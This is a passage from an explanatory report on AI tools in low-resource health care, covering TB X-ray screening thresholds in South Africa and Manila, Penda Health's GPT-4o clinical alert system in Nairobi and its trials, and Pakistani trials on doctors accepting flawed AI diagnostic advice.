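| Cost per case found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

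Xpert, the laboratory test, misses about a third of cases in this model, so even a programme that tests everyone finds only 65. The test also gives a false positive in about 2% of healthy people. Because the disease is so rare, these false positives outnumber correct diagnoses in every column except the last.

The cost per case falls as the threshold rises, mainly because higher thresholds miss the cases that are expensive to find, so the highest threshold is not necessarily the best value. Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 would find about 9 more people with tuberculosis at an extra cost of $74,400, or roughly $8,000 each. The model also doesn't count the people whom missed patients go on to infect.

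The study's design probably makes the specificity look lower than it would be in ordinary screening. The TB-free group came only from people who had already screened positive for symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, and left out the 31,704 who had screened negative. The sensitivity may be too high, because two of the five studies took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray and so would have missed anyone with TB who had neither.

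These problems matter less for the comparison with people, because expert readers looked at the same patients. When the experts flagged any abnormality, they caught 85.6% of cases and correctly passed 49.8% of the healthy. The software passed 54.1% of the healthy when its threshold was set to catch about the same share of cases. When the experts flagged only signs of active TB, they caught 70.7% and passed 63.5%, and the software at a threshold of 24 did better on both measures. This is fairly good support for WHO's view that the software can stand in for a human reader. It also means sending every X-ray to a radiologist for approval would not solve the accuracy problem.

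In three of the studies, researchers also checked how infectious the patients were. At a threshold of 5, the software caught all 44 patients who were probably infectious, and at 10 it caught 93% of them. However, some of the evidence for infectiousness came from cavities on the X-ray, which the software is good at detecting.

### Setting a threshold in Tondo, Manila

Tondo is a district of Manila with more than 650,000 people, about a third of whom live in extreme poverty. In May 2022 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began offering TB screening there from a truck with a digital X-ray machine. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases publishes a toolkit for setting CAD thresholds, but using it requires a full research study. Carnimeo and colleagues describe how the project developed a simpler method for CAD4TB version 7. They analysed the project's screening records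 and interviewed 15 staff members and officials.

The project based its first threshold on how many people its radiologists had sent for a laboratory test before it used the software, which was 224 of 641 (35%). Staff ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have sent about as many people as the radiologists did. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases at the start.

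The laboratory could accept only 30 of the software's referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, it referred 37.5% at a threshold of 25, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After nearly eight months, the team raised it again, to 32.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive Xpert tests | Cases per 100 people screened |
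|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 | 4.2 |

(The paper reports 14,739 people screened in total, although the three periods add up to 13,740.)

For the second increase, the team looked at what the laboratory had found just above the threshold. Of 473 people tested with scores from 28 to 31, seven had TB. By the team's estimate, moving to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 cases found so far, so the laboratory had been using 57 tests to find each of those seven people. The threshold of 60 that Carnimeo and colleagues attribute to the manufacturer would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%. That is only 18 tests saved for each person missed, and the team considered it unacceptable. (For the same version of the software, Scott and colleagues give the developer's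 threshold as 50. A programme that wanted to rely on the default would first have to find out what it was.)

The estimate of seven missed cases, or 2%, covers only people who scored at least 28. The project mostly did not test people below the threshold unless they had symptoms, so nobody knows how many cases were among them. In South Africa, even a threshold of 24 missed about 24% of cases. The two populations differ, and Tondo's figure may well be lower, but it is very unlikely to be 2%. After the second increase, the number of cases per 100 people screened also fell by more than the estimate would predict. That might be due to chance or to the truck visiting different neighbourhoods.

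The team did well to revisit the threshold and to show staff the test results behind each change. Staff had at first resisted making the screening less sensitive. The project also bought two more GeneXpert machines, which run the Xpert test, and hired technicians for them. A programme that can add testing capacity in this way has an alternative to raising the threshold.

### Children

None of this evidence applies to children under 15. WHO does not yet recommend CAD for them, according to EATG's text of the 2025 announcement. Scott and colleagues excluded them from their study, and estimate that children and young adolescents account for about 5–10% of the world's TB.

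TB often looks different in children than in adults. A staff member in Manila told Phillips and colleagues that the typical sign on a child's X-ray is enlarged lymph nodes, which the software did not seem to pick up. So it could give a low score to a child who very probably had TB. Phillips and colleagues conclude that a person still needs to read the X-rays when children are screened.

Lacking a radiologist does not by itself justify using the software on children, because the case for using it on adults also depends on evidence that it reads their X-rays about as well as people do. Children can also be tested without a radiologist by using molecular tests. Where these are available, WHO's *Tuberculosis* gives testing both respiratory and stool samples as the preferred strategy for children.

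### The dispute over mandatory human review

Guidelines and laws on medical AI often call for human oversight of every high-risk system, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics advises that people make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. The legal argument against requiring this everywhere is that a useful reviewer must be a medical expert who is competent to reject the software's answer, and clinics in poor areas often want AI because they have no such expert. If the law insists on one, patients there get no service. The right to health includes access to care as well as its quality, so a government has not done its duty if it protects people from a bad diagnosis by leaving them without any.

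People who argue this way still want oversight, but they would move the duty from the clinic to the state. The state would have to test and certify the software before anyone used it, regulate it afterwards and provide a remedy for people it harmed. They base this on the human right to benefit from scientific progress, which obliges governments to make useful technology available as well as safe.

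Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, doubting that a human reviewer helps much even when there is one. According to the summary and extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) published, they argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce the review to a formality. They call oversight that assumes people are continuously available "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads. They propose that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems and that liability fall on the organisations that build and deploy the tools. They also propose that clinicians treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, which would not help a clinic with no clinician.

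Tondo had radiologists, and its experience suggests that the worry about formalities is justified. Before the software arrived, they read every X-ray. Under the new procedure, they read only those that scored above the threshold. One staff member said that when one of these looked normal, the radiologist sometimes ticked whatever the software had marked, without agreeing with it, because the form required specific findings. Some staff wanted the power to order a test for people below the threshold. Another described radiologists overriding the software and referring a patient anyway, so practice may have been looser than the procedure.

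The procedure also assigned radiologists to the X-rays where their review could prevent the least harm. As in eye screening, a later test usually corrects a false alarm, but a missed case may go undetected until the patient gets worse. To catch the cases the software missed, radiologists would have to read the X-rays of the people it cleared. In the example above, with the lower threshold, they would have to read 6,940 X-rays to look for 10 cases.

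A radiologist might also miss those 10. In a study in rural South Africa that Chen and colleagues cite, expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed TB as normal. As with the eye photographs in Thailand, a second reader could still catch some of the software's misses, if the laboratory can handle the extra tests. That is a reasonable use of radiologists' time where they are available, but where there are none, the benefit of a second reader looks too small to justify refusing to screen adults at all.

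A better argument for keeping a human reader is that a doctor who looks at a chest X-ray for TB may notice other diseases, which the TB tests that follow a CAD score will not detect. Some Tondo residents did not realise that the software could miss other diseases. One man told Phillips and colleagues that the computer could "detect all your diseases". A programme that uses software alone needs to tell people clearly that a low score does not mean they are healthy.

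### Human controls without a human reader

People still make many of the decisions when software reads the X-ray. A technician tests the sputum before anyone starts treatment. A local team chooses the threshold, and managers watch the results and can change the threshold or stop using the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review by Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, including a co-author from WHO, calls for human oversight at key decision points, a record of what the software reported and what staff did about it, and a new check after every substantial update. On this view, the dispute is mainly about which steps people should handle.

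Places without radiologists may also lack the laboratory capacity to check the software's results. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* (2024) describes a trial phase in Ogun state, Nigeria, in which the team flagged an average of 96 people a day for testing, but its two GeneXpert machines could handle only 32 tests. More than 35% of the samples had to go elsewhere or wait beyond the 48-hour target. Power cuts caused errors that forced the team to repeat tests, and 15% of the people flagged could not cough up a sample on the spot, so the software's score was the only result they could get that day.

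A negative laboratory result can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who lived with a TB patient, in which a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of the 23 who had TB at the outset. Of those with a high CAD score and a negative first test, more than 30% were later found to have TB through further samples or follow-up. A clinic that treats the first negative result as final will send home people whom the software had correctly flagged.

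Calibration takes skills that a small clinic may not have. MSF, the international charity behind the Tondo project, had sent a radiologist and a radiographer to the Netherlands for training. The project also set its first threshold to match radiologists' readings. A district that has never had a radiologist would instead have to start with a threshold from a similar place and adjust it as laboratory results came in.

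Missed cases are the most serious mistakes and the hardest to monitor. To learn how many cases the software misses, a programme has to test some of the people it clears, much as auditors at India's Aravind eye hospitals regraded a sample of photographs. In the example above, testing a random 5% of the cleared group would take 347 tests, or nearly 12 days' work for a laboratory like Tondo's. The sample would include half a case on average, so most samples would contain none. A programme would have to combine many samples, or share them with neighbouring programmes, to get a useful estimate.

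Counting referrals is much cheaper. After the Lunit update, a programme that kept its old threshold would have gone from referring about 55% of people to 77%, and the longer laboratory queue would have made the problem obvious. An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because referrals would fall and the backlog would clear, which a busy manager could easily mistake for an improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that poorer programmes at least log the software version, track referrals, periodically test a random sample of the people cleared, and decide in advance what result would make them act.

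It also helps to offer tests to people with symptoms, whatever score the software gives them. In Tondo, anyone who reported a cough of two weeks or more, fever, weight loss, night sweats or coughing up blood could give a sputum sample. This needs no radiologist and allows testing of some of the sick people whom the software misses, but it doesn't help those without symptoms.

So a government that drops the requirement for a human reader should ask a programme to show that it has these other controls, starting with enough laboratory tests for the people it expects to refer. A national regulator's certificate cannot establish that the controls are in place, because that depends on the site.

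Cheaper tests would make the condition easier to meet. In March 2026 WHO issued guidelines on portable TB tests for use outside laboratories. The tests cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests, according to RTTNews' *New WHO Guidelines Promote Simple, Accessible TB Detection Tests*. WHO is also encouraging tongue swabs, which could help people who cannot produce sputum. Positive samples still need further testing, because the new tests do not yet detect resistance to rifampicin, one of the main TB drugs. But a programme no longer limited to 30 tests a day could lower its threshold and afford to test more of the people the software clears.

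## An AI adviser for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that assesses the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician then has to judge a criticism of their own work, usually with the patient still in the room, whereas people in the eye and tuberculosis programmes check the software's reading of an image.

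Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and treat all ages and conditions. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also reports that 60% of the deaths that health care could have averted in poorer countries occur among people who reached a health service, so better decisions inside the clinic could save many lives.

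### From the notes to the alert

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It works as follows:

1. The officer types the patient's vital signs and main complaint into the electronic record, followed by the history and examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment.
2. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the record system sends the information entered so far to GPT-4o. This is a large language model from OpenAI, a program trained on huge amounts of text, of the kind that runs ChatGPT. It receives the patient's age, sex, vital signs, notes and results, but no name or identity number.
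3. The model also receives Penda's instructions for that stage of the visit. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer changes the record or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model assesses it again.

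In one case, a blood test showed that a vomiting child aged two and a half had anaemia, but the officer recorded only tonsillitis. After a red alert flagged the anaemia, the officer added it to the diagnosis.

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

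GPT-4o cannot examine patients, so its advice depends on what staff measure and enter. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through the stethoscope she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The alert could appear only because someone had measured the boy's heart rate and typed it in. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, and in three of those cases AI Consult could not have helped because the officer never entered the necessary detail or the patient left early.

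### Fitting the advice to Kenya

GPT-4o learned mostly from text about richer health systems. Penda did not retrain it, but wrote local knowledge into the prompt, the instructions that accompany every request. The prompt describes the setting as a Nairobi clinic staffed by clinical officers. It rules out marking officers down for omitting tests that only a larger hospital can do. It also contains specific points of treatment:

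- Nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins are suitable first choices for urinary infections in Kenya. Co-trimoxazole is not, because of its use in managing TB.
- Children under five with diarrhoea should get fluids according to their weight and degree of dehydration, and zinc in every case.
- Zefcolin, a brand sold locally, is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin antibiotic.

The line about Zefcolin corrects a mistake that users had noticed. In interviews about an earlier version of the tool, one clinician complained that it could classify the syrup as an antibiotic (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Doctors who reviewed that version's advice found other mistakes about local usage and conditions (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The model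 had read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It had also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

A clinic network can correct a prompt in minutes, unlike training data, but the prompt covers only what somebody has thought to write down. After the 2025 rollout, clinicians were still asking for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Instructions can also conflict. Penda's prompt grades a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as yellow in one line and red in another.

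### When clinicians had to ask for advice

In the earlier version, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Obong’o and colleagues found that use grew from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Some officers clicked only when a case seemed difficult, so the button could not help them when they were confident but wrong.

Many who did ask changed nothing. In the safety review of the button version, Agweyu and colleagues had doctors examine 1,469 uses from July to September 2024. In 917 of them (62%), the officer made no change in response to the advice. In 362, the officer continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance. (Officers also adopted, at least in part, 67 of the tool's 115 harmful recommendations, a danger that the trials in Pakistan examine directly.)

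Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it checked every visit without waiting for a request.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report results for 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

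| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. By the raters' standard, officers with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits.

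UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that such high starting rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. Two doctors rating the same visit also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Another problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for officers with the tool and 490 for the other group. Suppose two officers both check a feverish child for a stiff neck, but only one records it, because an alert prompts them to. The raters would probably judge that officer's care to be better, even though both did the same check. This probably affects the result for history and examination most, but a fuller note can also make a diagnosis look better supported.

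OpenAI had a stake in the result. It paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting, and all but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The random assignment and blinded raters offer some protection against bias, so the finding deserves to be taken seriously, but it needed an independent test.

### How much depended on persuasion

Installing the tool made little difference at first. In February, officers had training and could see the alerts, but nobody followed up on whether they acted on them. The small reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month could have been due to chance. Penda also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts.

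In March Penda began a campaign. It appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. It also told each officer their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Some of this improvement came from technical fixes. During February many officers faced slow responses, and red alerts did not always appear, so Penda's engineers rewrote parts of the software. The study cannot separate the effect of those repairs from that of the coaching. The campaign also did not work for everyone, as the officers who ignored the most alerts slipped back towards the end.

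Ranking officers by their rate of unresolved alerts carries a risk, because they can lower it without correcting a mistake, by following a wrong alert or rewording a note until the pop-up stops. Penda's incentive was much milder than the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and its alerts were mostly good, but a manager using this measure should also check a sample of resolved alerts.

The safety reports show how serious it can be when clinicians ignore an alert or cannot see it. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version produced several red alerts that nobody at the clinic could see.

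### The randomised trial

The independent trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the study. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

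The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, not counting those who withdrew. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patients' groups, decided which reported events counted.

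After leaving out patients whom they could not reach and those who had seen several officers, the researchers analysed 9,347:

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Fever patients whose antibiotic use was correct | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

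The researchers then compared the odds of failure, meaning the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

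The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of the note.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw counts show slightly more failures with the tool, an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted result suggests fewer. Public accounts of the trial differed accordingly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease.

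Both figures can be right because the two groups of officers did not treat the same mix of patients. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the officers with the tool happened to see a much larger share of patients at some clinics than at others. They saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at the Zimmerman clinic but only 90 of the 675 at Pipeline.

Here is an invented example with two clinics. Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of them see an officer with the tool:

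| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined total makes it look harmful because most patients in the AI group were at the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic. It also prevents one officer with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

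The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to what the tool did. The trial's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. This is weaker support than 14 separate results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted result could also easily be due to chance, so it is still weak evidence of benefit.

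### Why better plans need not mean fewer failures

About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure. Many people who come to a primary care clinic have a cold or a stomach upset that will pass whatever the clinician prescribes. Sparing them an unnecessary antibiotic improves their care but doesn't change whether they recover. With so few failures to prevent, the trial could show a clear result only if the effect was very large. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

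The trial also could not measure benefits that appeared after 14 days, when it stopped following patients. For example, an officer who notices anaemia or high blood pressure may prevent serious illness years later. And a treatment plan helps only if the patient can afford the medicine and takes it.

The trial's count of failures also depended partly on whether patients came back. In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may conclude that the treatment hasn't worked. If the same happened in the trial, better prescribing could have increased the number of failures.

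The notes may have improved more than the care. The record system let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may have been rating some text written by GPT-4o. When the researchers checked specific practices, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescribing, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these checks covered few patients and could have missed a real change. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient after adjustment, compared with $0.04 for running the model, not counting the cost of building the system and supporting its users.

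Officers also have to act on an alert before it can help anyone, and the trial provides unusually direct evidence on whether they did.

### The review of 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts, along with the officers' responses:

| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| **The advice** | |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
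| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| **The officer's response** | |
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |
| **The panel's view of that response** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

The panel rated about 92% of the advice safe and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. This figure is not the rate at which officers rejected good advice, because they rejected only 23.2% of the advice outright, and some of the unjustified decisions may have been to follow bad advice.

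In at least 439 of the 716 unjustified decisions, an officer had safe advice, did not follow it fully and, in the panel's view, had no good reason. This minimum assumes that the 716 include all 195 cases in which the officer followed the advice fully and all 82 in which the advice was neutral or worse. In at least 289 of the unjustified decisions, the officer followed the advice in part. An officer might, for example, stop an unnecessary drug but not order the recommended test.

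These officers met two of the conditions for meaningful oversight: they could overrule the tool, and they could act on its warnings immediately. It is less certain that they had enough time, since Njeri said that her team may see five or six patients an hour. The review shows that a person with the final say can let a mistake through by ignoring a correct warning as well as by accepting a wrong answer. A rule that clinicians must always be free to reject the software's advice protects patients only from the mistake of accepting a wrong answer.

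This doesn't mean Penda should make the advice compulsory. If the officers had followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have acted on 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice, and a single dangerous prescription can do more harm than many missed improvements. Penda could ask officers for a short reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved, and have a senior colleague read a sample of the reasons. This would preserve the officers' authority while making it harder to click past a warning.

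The review cannot establish why officers departed from the advice. They may not have read it, may have disagreed, or may have known something not in the notes, such as that the patient could not pay for a test. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. The panel's ratings do not measure whether safe advice is worth a busy officer's attention.

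The panel may also have been too generous to the tool. Its members had read GPT-4o's advice before judging the officer's decision, so the advice could have influenced them. The review also covered only red alerts, so it could not show which mistakes AI Consult missed. In the 2025 safety reports, these included a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive test result that the officer had overlooked.

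### How far the results apply

Penda's clinics are urban and private, with laboratories, electronic records, and regular audits and peer review of clinicians. Those audits may have left less for the tool to improve than at other clinics. Clinicians at a rural public clinic might make more mistakes that software could catch, but the clinic might also lack the internet connection to run it and the drugs to act on its advice. Even at Penda, staff told Obong’o and colleagues that poor internet service delayed the tool's responses.

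The trial may also have underestimated what the tool can do. The researchers added no incentives for officers to use it, although the 2025 study suggests that persuasion mattered a great deal. Officers in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases with each other. Any who had used the tool during the rollout before joining the group without it would have retained some of what they had learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

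GPT-4o is now an old model. Penda chose it for its speed and designed the system so that another model could replace it. A newer model would probably give unsafe advice less often, but officers could ignore its advice just as easily.

The trial provides little evidence on rare harms. The analysis included only 31 hospital admissions and deaths. The adjusted odds ratio for these events was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut their odds by more than half or nearly doubled them. The trial's abstract describes the tool as "safe", but its discussion section states that the absence of a visible difference does not show that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

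Only continuing to monitor far more patients could settle that, and Kenyan regulation does not currently provide for it. The country's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. In their safety review of the button version, Agweyu and colleagues question why developers and clinics would take on the burden of continuous monitoring if no regulator requires it. Mateen is already working to bring the tool to other health systems around the world.

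## Trials in Pakistan of whether doctors catch AI errors

A team in Lahore, Pakistan, has studied doctors who go along with bad advice, the opposite mistake to that of clinicians at Penda, who often left good advice unused. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), leads the team, which includes an economist and several hospital doctors. They have run three randomised trials, all using written cases and with doctors who had taken a course on AI.

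### The planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors from several Pakistani medical institutions had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each case came with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors could read or ignore, and they could also consult ordinary references.

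Half the doctors received unaltered, error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

The doctors listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

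| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave half marks for a reasonable answer that was not the best one, so its figures for the top diagnosis are not quite the share of cases that doctors got right.

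The loss of 14 points is an average over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points, or about 23 based on the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points. These figures are inferred, not measured. The fall on the flawed cases could be smaller if doctors who noticed an error began to distrust the correct advice and did worse on the other three cases too.

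However, NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not have misled the rest, so the loss among doctors who read it was probably larger than the average.

### Whether the machine was to blame

The scores may have been lower because the advice was wrong, not because it came from a machine. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same wrong suggestion in a textbook or hearing it from a senior colleague. To show automation bias, the researchers would have needed another group of doctors who received the same flawed advice but believed a person had written it.

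AI errors that doctors miss can harm patients whatever the psychological cause, so this uncertainty matters more when a hospital chooses a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, it may help to tell them how often the machine is wrong. If any confident suggestion can mislead them, it may be better to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's.

Another gap in the design may be more serious: nobody in the trial worked without AI, and everyone in the comparison group had error-free AI advice. Suppose a doctor spots a planted error and discards the advice. She must then solve the case herself, while a doctor in the comparison group has a sound answer on the screen. She will probably score lower, even though she has shown no automation bias. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from trusting bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate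 the two. It also cannot show whether doctors would do better without AI.

### Doctors with and without AI

The same team had already studied that question with different doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 doctors, of whom 58 finished. One group could use GPT-4o alongside ordinary resources. The other could not use language models but could use anything else, such as the medical database PubMed or Google without its AI summaries.

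| | With GPT-4o | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic reasoning score | 71.4% | 42.6% |
| Average time per case | 604 seconds | 635 seconds |

After adjustment, access to the AI raised scores by 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Cases took about six seconds less with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That gain is almost the same size as the inferred loss of 28 points on the flawed cases. Taken literally, the two together would mean that doctors with flawed advice did about as well as doctors with no AI, but the figures come from different trials, so the match may be a coincidence. Average scores also don't distinguish a doctor who is confidently wrong, and may start the wrong treatment, from one who is unsure and may order another test or refer the patient. Still, the planted errors are not a good argument for taking the AI away from these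 doctors, especially since a model in ordinary use should be wrong much less than half the time.

GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. This counts against having a human approve every diagnosis, because on average the doctors made the answers worse. But according to LUMS, doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of that 31% is probably noise in the marking, but a reviewer who could identify the cases where doctors do better would be very useful.

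### What the training achieved

Both groups in this trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, so it cannot support the conclusion LUMS draws from it, that such training is essential. None of the three trials compared trained doctors with untrained ones.

An earlier American trial looks like a comparison of that kind. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that poor prompting is one of several proposed explanations for the lack of a clear gain, and that nobody tested any of them. Better prompting might explain why the Pakistani doctors gained so much more. But they may simply have had more to gain, since they started from 42.6%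 and the Americans from 74%, though the trials used different cases and models.

The planted-error trial is better evidence about the limits of training. The doctors in it had spent 20 hours on a course that covered how to judge the AI's answers, and many probably knew that the researchers were interested in how they used the AI. They still did much worse when its advice was wrong, though training may have reduced the effect.

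### A traffic light on the advice

In 2026 the team tested a warning signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups had errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw two cues:

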